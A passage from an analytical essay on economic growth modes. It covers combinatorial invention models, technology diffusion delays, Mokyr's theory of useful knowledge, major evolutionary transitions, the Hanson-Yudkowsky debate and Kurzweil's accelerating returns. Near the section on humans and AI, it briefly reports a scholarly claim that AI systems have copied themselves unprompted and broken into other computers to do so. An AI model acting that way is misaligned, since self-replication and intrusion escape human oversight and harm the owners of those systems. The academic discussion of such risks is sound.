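It is also possible to get a sudden takeoff without any such chain. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people invent new goods by modifying old ones or combining up to four of them, as they combined a glider with an engine to make an aeroplane. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then in each period

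increase in M = P·(α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + α₄C(M,4))

where C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M. The constant P scales the chance of success, and the α's make larger combinations less likely to work.

The chances never change, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Fifty kinds of goods make 230,300 possible groups of four, and a hundred kinds make 3.9 million, 17 times as many. So the number of goods barely changes for a very long time and then shoots up. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the industrial revolution needed no special cause, and that its time and place, England around 1800, were largely accidental. Rulers who seize inventors' goods lower P and delay the takeoff, but it eventually comes as long as P stays above some small positive value.

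When M is large, groups of four dominate, and the growth rate of M rises roughly with its cube. This is the single curve again, with B close to 3, so it has the same difficulty explaining the steady growth of the last two centuries. The model also takes population from historical estimates and starts with only 50 or 88 kinds of goods in the year 1, which Koppl and colleagues chose to match the growth of world output. It is more convincing as proof that a sudden takeoff can happen without a special cause than as an account of what happened in England.

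### What the shape of the curve can't show

Inferring a single mechanism from a smooth curve is equally wrong. Nielsen (2016) makes this mistake in *The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data*, which attacks Oded Galor's division of economic history into a Malthusian regime, a transitional one and modern growth. Nielsen plots 1 divided by GDP, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. He finds such lines in several regions and argues that nobody can divide a straight line into parts with different mechanisms. He concludes that there was no Malthusian trap to escape from.

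The argument fails even if the lines are straight, because total GDP can grow a great deal in a Malthusian economy. The plot also hides recent changes, because once GDP has grown tenfold, all later growth fits into the bottom tenth of the graph. The data have no points between the years 1 and 1000, or between 1000 and 1500, so Nielsen relies mainly on the period since 1500.

Many separate innovations can also add up to what looks like smooth exponential growth, if they arrive often enough. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, describes how each innovation raises output quickly at first and then more slowly, as the tractor did once the farms that gained most had bought one.

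In fact, even a perfect hyperbola can come from separate modes. For B = 1, the curve is proportional to 1/(t_c − t), and

1/(t_c − t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−g(t_c − t)) dg

The right-hand side adds exponential terms with every possible growth rate g, and the faster ones start out much smaller. This sum is Hanson's sum of exponentials with infinitely many modes. One accelerating process would therefore produce the same series for world product as infinitely many separate processes, each growing at its own steady rate, and no one could tell them apart even with perfect data on output.

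Neither a smooth growth curve nor a kink in it shows whether the mechanism behind growth changed. To argue that industry was a new mode, a historian has to identify something people began to do differently, such as systematic research, and give evidence that growth would have been slower without it.

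## Producing innovations faster and spreading them faster

Systematic research could have raised growth in the industrial era by producing more discoveries or by getting discoveries sooner to the people who could use them. Accounts of industrial growth often treat these as one change, although they affect growth very differently.

### Seeds, artifacts and specialists

Hanson's conjecture about what distinguishes industry from farming covers both producing innovations and spreading them. He suggests that in the farming era, knowledge spread mostly as seeds and artifacts that people passed from place to place. A better strain of wheat reached a village after a neighbouring village had grown it. In the industrial era, knowledge also moves through networks of articulate specialists. A chemist in Edinburgh can learn from a chemist in Paris even if nobody living between them knows any chemistry.

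Hanson's evidence is that the number of scientific journals was already doubling roughly every 15 years from about 1750. The industrial term in his four-term fit grows at the same rate. Between 1750 and 1903, when it becomes the largest term, it doubles about ten times, which is roughly a thousandfold increase. The number of journals would have grown by about the same factor over that period.

Hanson calls this evidence weak, with good reason. The match depends on what one counts. In the figures he takes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson's two models also give different doubling times for industry, 15 years and 6.3 years. He suggests that published papers fit the first and some broader measure of scientific activity fits the second. With so many measures and two doubling times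 to compare them with, a match was fairly likely. The number of journals had also doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, so the network of specialists did not grow at one fixed rate.

Even a perfect match couldn't distinguish between the two claims. A new journal may appear because specialists have more findings to report, or because they want a better way to circulate those they already have.

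### What a shorter delay does to growth

A simple model shows what faster spread can do by itself. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, distinguish the technology people actually use, A, from the technology they would use if every innovation spread instantly, T. The second is the frontier, and it improves at a constant rate g:

T(t) = T₀e^(gt)

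If innovations take τ years to come into use, then

A(t) = T(t − τ) = T₀e^(g(t − τ))

As long as τ stays the same, technology in use grows at the rate g, exactly as fast as the frontier. A shorter delay moves the whole path upwards without making it steeper. Suppose the frontier improves by 2 per cent a year, output moves in step with technology in use, and the delay falls from 45 years to 15. Output then rises by a factor of

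e^(0.02 × 30) ≈ 1.8

compared with what it would have been. Afterwards it grows by 2 per cent a year, as before.

The change could still look like a new growth rate while it lasts. If the delay shrinks by six months every year, the economy takes in a year and a half of frontier progress each year and grows by 3 per cent instead of 2. At that pace the delay takes 60 years to fall from 45 years to 15, and output more than doubles twice in that time. But a delay can't fall below zero, and the total gain from removing it equals the frontier's growth over the length of the delay. A farming economy that doubled every 900 years would have gained one extra doubling from removing a 900-year delay.

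Nelson and Phelps also consider a more realistic version, in which people adopt new methods faster when they are further behind:

dA/dt = c(T − A)

Here c is the share of the gap that users close each year. Technology in use eventually settles at a fixed fraction of the frontier:

A/T = c / (c + g)

With g at 2 per cent and c at 5 per cent, people use about 71 per cent of what is available. If c doubles to 10 per cent, growth rises at first from 2 to 4 per cent a year. But as users catch up, less remains for them to adopt, and more than half of the extra growth disappears within six years. Eventually they use 83 per cent of what is available, and growth returns to 2 per cent.

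These models were meant to explain why education has economic value. Nelson and Phelps point out that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier, though they concede that some of these farmers simply came from prosperous and progressive families. In both models, the ability to adopt quickly is valuable only while the frontier keeps moving, because even slow adopters eventually catch up if it stops.

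### Measured delays

Countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, according to *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 166 countries over two centuries.

They infer most of these dates from the shape of a country's adoption curve, because records of first use are scarce. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. For example, an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), dates the invention of steam and motor ships to an American patent of 1788 and estimates that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method is unreliable for single cases. Nearly a third of the draft's estimates were implausible because they placed adoption more than ten years before the technology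 was invented.

The draft's results fit the delay model well. Differences in adoption dates account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries, which is a level effect. Japan and the later East Asian growth miracles cut their adoption delays sharply during their booms, as the model predicts for a temporary burst of growth.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the method to 31 technologies and finds an average delay of 41 years. Most newer technologies spread much faster, though solar power is a clear exception.

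| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Part of this decline comes from how the delays are measured. The 4G data end in 2023, so they cannot show a delay of more than 14 years, whereas the spindle data could show delays of up to two centuries. The mobile figures also count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Still, Comin and Hobijn, using older data, also found that delays shrank throughout the two centuries they studied, starting long before the digital era.

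The trend that Fink and colleagues estimate implies a typical delay of about 77 years for something invented in 1820 and about 26 years for something invented in 1920. A typical country would therefore have received a century of inventions in 48 years, between about 1897 and 1945. Under the delay model, the technology it used would have improved twice as fast as the frontier over that period. This large effect can't happen again on the same scale, because eliminating the remaining 26-year delay would add only 26 years of progress.

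The arrival of a technology is also a poor guide to how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues put the average intensity in developing economies at 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones. Closing that gap would make developing economies much richer, but in the model it would be another level effect.

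### When faster spread leads to more discovery

The delay model's assumption that the frontier's pace doesn't depend on what people use is questionable. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, rather than from research laboratories. If so, a technology that reaches users sooner also starts to improve sooner.

To include this, suppose that the frontier advances in proportion to the technology in use:

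dT/dt = bA(t), with A(t) = T(t − τ)

The steady growth rate then has to satisfy

g = b·e^(−gτ)

and the delay now affects growth permanently. If growth is 2 per cent a year with a delay of 45 years, b must be about 4.9 per cent. Cutting the delay to 15 years raises growth to about 3.1 per cent for good, and removing it raises growth to 4.9 per cent.

Faster spread can therefore raise growth, but by much too little to explain the roughly 60-fold speedup between farming and industry. Ending delays could explain all of that speedup only if an ordinary farming-era innovation had taken about 5,300 years to come into use, which is most of the farming era. If the delay had been 1,000 years, ending it would only have made growth a little more than twice as fast.

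Even the smaller effect depends on the generous assumption that ideas don't get harder to find as technology improves. If they do, and population grows at a fixed rate, as in Jones's model, the long-run growth rate no longer depends on the delay, and faster spread is again a level effect. The assumption suits a Malthusian economy better, because better technology supports more people, and the extra inventors can make up for the harder search.

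Faster spread can also help inventors by giving them more to combine. If ten isolated villages each have ten techniques of their own, each village can form 45 pairs of techniques, which makes 450 in all. Once the villages are in contact, everyone can choose from a hundred techniques, which form 4,950 possible pairs. In the iron industry, for example, Henry Cort used an ordinary rolling mill to weld pieces of hot scrap iron together. His process inspired William Forbes, a naval contractor, to use grooved rollers to make better copper bolts for ships.

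Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, call a population whose members learn from one another a collective brain. They argue that inventions come mainly from people recombining and improving what others already do, so a large and well-connected group should invent more than a small one with equally clever members. It should also lose fewer skills, since a skill known to only a few people can die with them. Kremer's comparison of regions separated by rising seas fits this view, particularly the Tasmanians' loss of bone tools.

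In Kremer's loop, growth is proportional to the number of people who share ideas, so joining two equal and completely isolated regions doubles growth in both. A 60-fold increase would take sixty such regions. But most people already lived in the Old World, where ideas spread between regions, though slowly. Contact with the other regions after 1500 brought in new crops but relatively few additional inventors.

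Better communication might also change how firms organise what they know. In the growth model of *Organizing Growth* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg 2007), people build organisations around a technology and learn to solve the problems it creates. Each additional piece of knowledge is worth less than the last, and eventually they abandon the technology for a radically new one. Better communication allows larger organisations, which use labour and knowledge more efficiently, and the long-run growth rate rises. The accumulated expertise also helps radical innovations appear, so here too communication raises growth through discovery.

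### Why invention did not fizzle out

The economic historian Joel Mokyr asks why the burst of invention that began in Britain after about 1760 led to lasting growth, when earlier European bursts had petered out. Those earlier bursts included mechanical clocks in the late Middle Ages and cast iron in the fifteenth century. *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr 2005) argues that if progress had consisted only of spreading and standardising the best existing methods, it "would eventually have run into diminishing returns and fizzled out". The delay model implies something very similar.

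His explanation relies on two kinds of useful knowledge. Propositional knowledge is about how nature works, and includes both scientific theories and catalogues of facts, such as which fertiliser suits which soil. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to do something, as in a recipe or a machine's design. People can use a recipe for centuries without knowing why it works, but they will find it hard to improve because they can't tell which steps matter. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences emphasises this point in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), which explains why Mokyr received half of that year's economics prize.

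The hot blast, a fuel-saving ironmaking method dating from 1828, shows how the two kinds of knowledge can work together. James Neilson learned of the French chemist Gay-Lussac's calculation of how much gases expand when heated, then used laboratory experiments to persuade Scottish ironmasters to try the method. Better instruments and machines, in turn, gave scientists new facts to explain.

Mokyr gives the spread of knowledge a large role through what he calls access costs, the costs of acquiring knowledge that someone else already has. An ironmaster, for example, must find out that the knowledge exists, locate someone who can supply it, acquire it, and check whether it is reliable. *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* treats the rise of open science as a fall in these costs. Researchers published their methods in a shared vocabulary in return for recognition, so outsiders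 could find and use their results.

According to Mokyr, easier access to knowledge let producers copy the best methods and let inventors recombine existing methods and learn why they worked. In the delay model, copying only brings the technology in use closer to the frontier, while recombination and explanation can move the frontier itself. Mokyr's remark about printing supports this distinction. He observes that if cheap copies had been enough, the Industrial Revolution might have occurred in the sixteenth century.

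A long-standing objection is that science contributed little to the first industrial inventions. Mokyr largely accepts this for inventions before 1800, but replies that historians have defined useful knowledge too narrowly by looking only for scientific theories. Eighteenth-century investigators measured and tabulated heat, materials and chemical reactions well before they understood them. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any improvement draws on some fact about nature.

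Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, instead criticises the work the prize honoured for neglecting energy. If coal was essential, better ways to produce ideas may have been necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient.

### A test on 300,000 titles

Mokyr's loop is unusual among explanations of industry because it has been tested without growth figures. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, analysed about 300,000 English publication titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged 55 words and often served as short abstracts. He used a language model trained on historical text to compare each title with earlier and later work, and from this estimated how innovative the work was and how much it drew on other fields.

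If Mokyr is right, practical works that drew more on theory should at some point have become more innovative than other practical works, and the same should be true of theoretical works that drew on practice. Koschnick finds that the relationship was neutral or negative in the early seventeenth century and turned positive around 1740, a little before the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution. Borrowing from 14 unrelated fields, including poetry and drama, shows no such pattern. The results also hold when a language model rewrites all the titles in a plainer style, so changing fashions in titles probably don't explain them.

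This is good evidence that the way people produced innovations changed before growth rose much, but weaker evidence that the change caused the growth. The estimates are correlations between titles, and Koschnick notes that they measure whether borrowed knowledge was productive, not how much knowledge people produced.

Theoretical and practical innovation can also increase each other without producing self-sustaining growth. Suppose that 1 per cent more innovation in theory raises practical innovation by 0.3 per cent, and the reverse effect is equally strong. After one trip round this loop, the original 1 per cent has produced only another 0.09 per cent of innovation in theory, and further trips add almost nothing. The loop would sustain itself only if the two effects multiplied together reached at least one.

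### Which version can define a mode

Growth depends on the percentage by which a year's innovations improve existing technology, so the claim about discovery should be about that percentage. The number of innovations per year is a less precise measure because it rises in any economy whose stock of ideas grows exponentially, even if the growth rate never changes.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the 2025 prize, model this through creative destruction, in which better products displace older ones. In the simplest version,

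growth rate = innovations per year × ln(size of each improvement)

where an improvement of 10 per cent has a size of 1.1. One such improvement every five years gives growth of about 1.9 per cent a year. If innovations came 60 times as often, growth would be 60 times as fast, for as long as they kept coming.

But this assumes that the next 10 per cent is no harder to find than the last. In Jones's model it is harder, so even a more productive way of doing research raises only the level of technology, not its long-run growth rate. He estimates that 1 − φ is about 3 for the modern United States, so the level of technology eventually rises with the cube root of research productivity. A method that made every researcher 60 times as productive would raise technology about fourfold in the long run, and these two doublings are too few to count as a new mode of growth.

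A new method of discovery can therefore define a mode only if research expands fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and keeps doing so for more than a few doublings of output. This makes the growth of science a better candidate than any single improvement in scientific method. The number of specialists grew for two centuries, partly because a richer economy could afford more of them, so the production criterion depends on a feedback loop between output and research.

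Faster spread can count as part of a new mode only if it gives inventors more to work with and the frontier moves faster and keeps doing so. A historian can look for such a change in journals, patents and inventors' careers without consulting the growth curve. Recognising it at the time is much harder. Someone who counted scientific journals in 1750 could have seen that their number was growing faster than the economy, but couldn't have known that it would keep doubling for another two centuries.

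## Major transitions in evolution as a model for growth modes

Under the remaining mechanistic criterion, a new mode begins when information starts to pass between individuals or generations by a new route. Evolutionary biologists have argued about a similar rule since 1995, when John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. The book lists eight events that made some living things more complex, from the first self-copying molecules inside a membrane to human societies with language.

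Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined these transitions mainly as changes in how organisms store and transmit information, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. DNA, for example, replaced RNA, a less stable molecule, as the material of genes. They also noticed that in many transitions, units that had reproduced on their own could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside cells.

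### What the transitions have in common

Jablonka and Lamb (2006) compared the transitions feature by feature in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*. They split the third transition in two, because DNA and the genetic code probably arose separately, and added the nervous system, which they call "the big omission". The table gives their answers for four features, with the original numbering.

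| Transition | Whole made of formerly independent units? | New kind of hereditary information? | New way of passing it on? | New way of storing it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-copying molecules to the first simple cells | yes | possibly | yes | yes |
| 2. Separate genes to chromosomes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3a. RNA to DNA as the hereditary material | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3b. Genetic code and proteins | no | no | no | yes |
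| 4. Bacteria-like cells to cells with a nucleus | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5. Asexual clones to sexual populations | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6. Single cells to plants, animals and fungi | yes | no | no | yes |
| Added: nervous system | no | no | no | yes |
| 7. Solitary animals to colonies and social groups | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8. Primate groups to human societies with language | no | yes | yes | yes |

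No column has a yes in every row. The storage column comes closest, lacking one only for cells with a nucleus. Four of the ten transitions did not build a larger whole out of independent units. Language is one of them, because a community of speakers is still a social group, as it was before language.

Jablonka and Lamb had overlooked the nervous system in their earlier work because they were looking for ways information passes between animals, and the nervous system carries it within one animal. But the nervous system also let animals learn by watching each other, which eventually created a new way to pass information between generations. Whether it belongs on the list of major transitions depends on whether the criterion covers processing information or only passing it on. The same choice would affect how one classifies the computer.

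### One list or two

Other biologists have drawn up very different lists. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the original eight alongside Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution, which include photosynthesis, sight and warm blood, and Eugene Koonin's six transitions, which include viruses and the main groups of bacteria-like cells. Only the cell with a nucleus appears on all three lists.

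Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson titled their 2011 critique *The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution* because they thought the eight events were not all of one kind. Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell object that the list leaves out events such as when photosynthetic microbes filled the air with oxygen, which transformed the conditions for almost all later life. The list omits this event because it changed how organisms get energy, while the two official features concern information and larger wholes. Naudé similarly complains that theories of industrial growth neglect coal.

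The biologist David Queller said that the 1995 book was two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, accepts this and calls it "a feature rather than a bug". He concedes that anyone can define a list arbitrarily, but stresses how its items belong together. In his view, the transitions share a family of features, and nobody claimed that every transition had all of them.

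Many biologists have since settled on the cooperation half of the theory. *What are the major transitions?* describes how Richard Michod and colleagues revised the theory to focus on how new evolutionary individuals emerge, meaning wholes that reproduce as units. This gives the list of transitions a single criterion, but language and DNA no longer qualify.

Szathmáry kept both halves but revised the list to seven entries. He treats chromosomes as part of the origin of cells, and sex as part of the origin of cells with a nucleus. He adds plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, and still ends the list with language.

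He also added a category of limited transitions, which have the usual features of a major transition but did not produce a great variety of descendants. Ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, keep one nucleus for reproduction and another for running the cell, much as animals keep their eggs and sperm separate from the rest of the body. Ciliates never diversified as animals did, so Szathmáry classes their transition as limited. He says only time can show whether a new transition is major or limited. Even in biology, then, whether a transition with the right mechanism counts as major depends on its consequences.

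Someone who first collects important events and then looks for a rule will probably need more than one rule to cover them all. Hanson's longest list includes farming and industry because world product grew faster, but it includes animal brains because brains grew. Michod solved this problem by choosing one rule and dropping whatever failed it. For growth modes, a rule about world product would keep farming and industry and drop animal brains, while a rule about information would give a very different list.

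### Language, writing and farming

Language fits the information criterion best. It lets people pass on knowledge that nobody present can demonstrate, such as where to find water in a drought. Szathmáry also distinguishes between limited and unlimited heredity. An animal with a dozen alarm calls can send a dozen messages, while a speaker with 1,000 words can form 10³⁰ different ten-word strings. Even if only one in a trillion of those strings makes sense, that leaves 10¹⁸ messages.

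It is less clear that language started the foraging era. Szathmáry describes a theory that the first words arose in *Homo erectus*, when groups had to cooperate to scavenge large carcasses. This would place the origin of language close to the beginning of Hanson's foraging mode, two million years ago. Roodman suspects that language changed how technology developed only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. That is near the end of the era, and the population estimates are too sparse to show whether growth changed then.

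Writing and printing are also new ways to store and transmit information. A written text can reach people who never meet its author, and it can hold tables of figures that nobody could memorise. No accepted step in world growth matches either invention. Requiring a new system with unlimited heredity would exclude both, since speech already had that, but it would also exclude farming and industry, leaving no new mode after language.

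Farming has the opposite problem. It sped up growth enormously, yet early farmers taught their children by talking and showing, as foragers did. The best candidate for a new means of transmission is the seed, which Hanson counts among the main ways that knowledge spread in the farming era. Seeds carried the results of many generations of selection and needed no explanation. Jablonka and Lamb count something as information only if a receiver responds to its form in a useful way. For wheat genes, that receiver is the next wheat plant, as it was before farming. Farmers changed which seeds grew and how far they travelled. One can call this a new transmission system, but under so broad a definition it would be hard to find a major innovation without one.

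Industry is a borderline case. The growing networks of specialists changed who could learn from whom, but they did not depend on a new medium, since printing was about three centuries old by 1750. S
exual reproduction made a similar change in evolution. Genes had passed mostly from parent to offspring within a single lineage, until sex allowed a whole population to exchange them. Jablonka and Lamb count this as a change in how information passes between generations, but Szathmáry no longer gives sex its own place on the list.

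A defender of the information criterion could reply that new systems take a long time to take full effect. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out that an ordinary short-term advantage can drive a transition with radical consequences. Separate genes in an early cell compete to copy themselves, but genes joined in a chromosome all replicate at the same time, which reduces the conflict. Natural selection could have favoured chromosomes for that reason alone, although they later made complex networks of genes possible. Writing could likewise have spread because it helped people record debts, long before it made modern science possible.

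This is plausible, and it would make writing a precondition for industrial growth. But we can't use a rule to date a growth mode if it allows a delay of 5,000 years between the new system and the faster growth. The rule still doesn't explain farming, which sped up growth before anyone could write.

The other half of the biologists' theory suits farming better. In a farming town, a potter depends on others for food, and they depend on the potter for storage jars. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, report proposals that human society is, or may become, a new level of organisation that dominates the people in it, as an organism dominates its cells. But the potter's children can move to another town or take up farming, whereas a liver cell can't leave the body and start a new one. Szathmáry says that human groups are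 too short-lived to make a major transition in the purely biological sense. On a strict reading, no growth mode passes this test, though both farming and industry would pass a looser one that requires only greater specialisation.

### Yudkowsky's objection to farming

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about analogy, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), was partly about which events to include. Hanson listed "perhaps four" jumps in growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong list and that farming "sets too low a standard".

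Yudkowsky's own model of a great break in history was the first replicator, a molecule or set of molecules that made copies of itself. Before it existed, nothing accumulated. A star that burned for an unusually long time did not pass this on to other stars. A replicator occasionally made errors in copying. Some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves, and these became the starting points for further errors. Yudkowsky calls this a search through possible designs, and says that the search matters rather than the amount of material produced.

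He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone replaces the first few tons of replicators on the early Earth with a few dozen modern cells. A biologist who measured only the total mass of life would record a collapse, even though evolution had jumped ahead by billions of years. The mass would soon recover. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so a few dozen of them would need about 56 doublings to reach three tons, which takes less than three days at one doubling an hour.

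On this view, a new era begins when something new starts searching for designs. Natural selection searched by trial and error over many generations, while human brains can search within one lifetime. Applied strictly, this rule puts foraging, farming and industry in the same era, because the same kind of brain did the searching throughout.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a trend is unreliable once the process that produces it has changed. Human engineers thinking at human speed made the price of computing power fall steadily for decades. If much better designers thought a million times as fast, he would expect faster progress, though he declines to say how much faster.

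In a comment on one of the later posts, Hanson replied that he cared about farming because growth had suddenly sped up about a hundredfold. By "farming" he meant whatever caused that change. He thought writing was implausible as the main cause and professional specialisation was a more promising candidate. Yudkowsky had also named specialisation as a bigger advance than the increase in numbers, so their views of history were closer than they appear from their lists.

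Hanson's more general defence was that concepts from the economics of growth have already helped explain many different events, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself. Hanson also offered a counterexample to the idea that a better way of searching is enough. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people design still better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community.

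Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and the first human brains partly to how quickly the output of each fed into further improvement. This is the same feedback criterion, with more emphasis on speed.

Hanson's reply justifies keeping farming on a list of changes in growth, but defining farming by its effect on growth is circular and doesn't help anyone recognise the next change early. One could in principle apply Yudkowsky's standard in advance, but it has no unit of measurement, so people who disagree about whether writing improved the search more than farming did cannot settle it. Hanson was also less committed to his series than the dispute might suggest. He put the chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

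### Humans and AI as an evolutionary unit

Some biologists now apply the theory to artificial intelligence. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, a 2023 paper by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, separates transitions that only change how organisms store and transmit information from those that also create a new unit of selection. The distinction matters because it is far easier for AI to change how information is stored and transmitted than to create a new unit of selection. A trained model's abilities can move to another computer as a file, while a person needs years to learn a skill from someone else.

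The test for a new unit is much stricter. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) argues that a person and an AI system would form one evolutionary individual only if the combination itself reproduced and passed on its traits. People and current language models don't meet this condition. Developers retrain and update the models, so improvements accumulate, but people have children independently of the models. Rainey classes language and tools the same way, as things that changed human evolution without creating a new kind of individual.

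He gives an example of what would qualify. Suppose every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used, including what those systems had learned. Families would then differ in their combinations of people and software, and children would inherit the combination. If some combinations left more descendants than others, natural selection would act on people and their software together.

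Rainey also applies the idea to companies, which compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy it to a new site, where it could recruit new staff. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably.

Szathmáry has also considered AI systems that evolve without human partners. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their earlier warning that such systems could bring a new major transition. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks they overstate how close it is. They answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have broken into other computers to do so. They accept that this is not yet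 evolution, which also requires the copies to have inherited differences that affect how well they spread.

None of these tests refers to economic growth. Families could hand down AI systems for generations while world product kept doubling every 19 years. And if enough factory owners replaced all their workers with machines that never reproduce in Rainey's sense, output might grow many times faster without any new evolutionary individual emerging.

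## Technological paradigms that do not change economy-wide growth

A technology can also improve very quickly without much effect on total output. The inventor Ray Kurzweil collected the best-known examples. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that evolution speeds up, first in living things and then in technology, because each stage provides better tools for the next. He divides this history into paradigms, by which he means methods of solving a problem, such as making computers faster by shrinking the transistors on a chip.

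### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil says that each paradigm follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limit. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve,

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where P is performance, K is the most the method can achieve and t₀ is the date when it is halfway there. The growth rate is r(1 − P/K). A method at 1 per cent of its limit therefore improves at almost the full rate r, while one at 90 per cent of its limit improves at only a tenth of r.

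According to Kurzweil, engineers have usually switched to another method with a higher limit by then. If three successive methods each improve performance a thousandfold before reaching their limits, together they improve it a billionfold.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy with each of 49 calculators and computers. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators (used for the 1890 American census), telephone-style relays (used to break German codes in the Second World War), vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. It rose about 250 trillion-fold in the twentieth century on Kurzweil's fitted curve, while world product rose 37-fold in Hanson's series.

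Kurzweil explains the speed-up with a small feedback model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to what people know about building computers, W. That knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing people do, which is V times the amount they spend on it, N:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

Combining the two gives

growth rate of V = c₁c₂N

Computers thus improve at a constant rate if spending is constant, and faster and faster if spending keeps growing. But spending on computers can't outgrow the economy forever, because it would eventually use up all income. The acceleration therefore depends on growth in the wider economy, which the model leaves out.

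Kurzweil applies his law to all technology, but some chains of technologies have stopped, as in transport. The economist Robert Gordon points out in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) that people and goods moved at the speed of "the hoof and the sail" until 1830, and then faster and faster until the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Airliners now fly slightly slower than the 707 to save fuel. Railways, cars, propeller aircraft and jets made up a chain much like Kurzweil's, but no faster method has come into general use since.

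Kurzweil also predicted that the underlying growth rate of the whole economy would keep doubling about every decade, which is easier to check than claims about the pace of progress. Starting from the 3.5 per cent a year that American policy makers then considered safe, growth would have reached 7 per cent around 2011 and 14 per cent around 2021. Growth did not come close to these rates, and Davidson finds that, if anything, it has slowed recently in the leading economies.

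Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss many improvements in products and so understate growth by at least a percentage point a year. He may well be right, but a steady error of that size can't hide a growth rate that doubles every decade. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for hidden gains in the industries that use computers. If computers had improved much more than the statistics show, unexplained productivity growth in those industries should have surged. He found no broad rise of this kind up to 2014.

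### A fast sector in a slow economy

Kurzweil's chart shows computing per dollar, while a growth mode concerns total output. The two are connected by the fast sector's share of the economy, s:

g = s·g_f + (1 − s)·g_r

Here g_f is growth in the fast sector and g_r is growth in the rest of the economy. A sector that makes up 1 per cent of output and grows by 40 per cent a year adds 0.4 percentage points to the economy's growth rate.

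If its prices held steady, this sector would soon make up most of the economy, and total output would be growing by more than 20 per cent a year by the time the sector reached half. But products that improve quickly also get cheaper, and a sector's share depends on what people spend on its products, which is price times quantity. Whether the share rises therefore depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. The table shows what happens when a price halves.

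| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41 per cent | down 29 per cent |
| 1 | up 100 per cent | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183 per cent | up 41 per cent |

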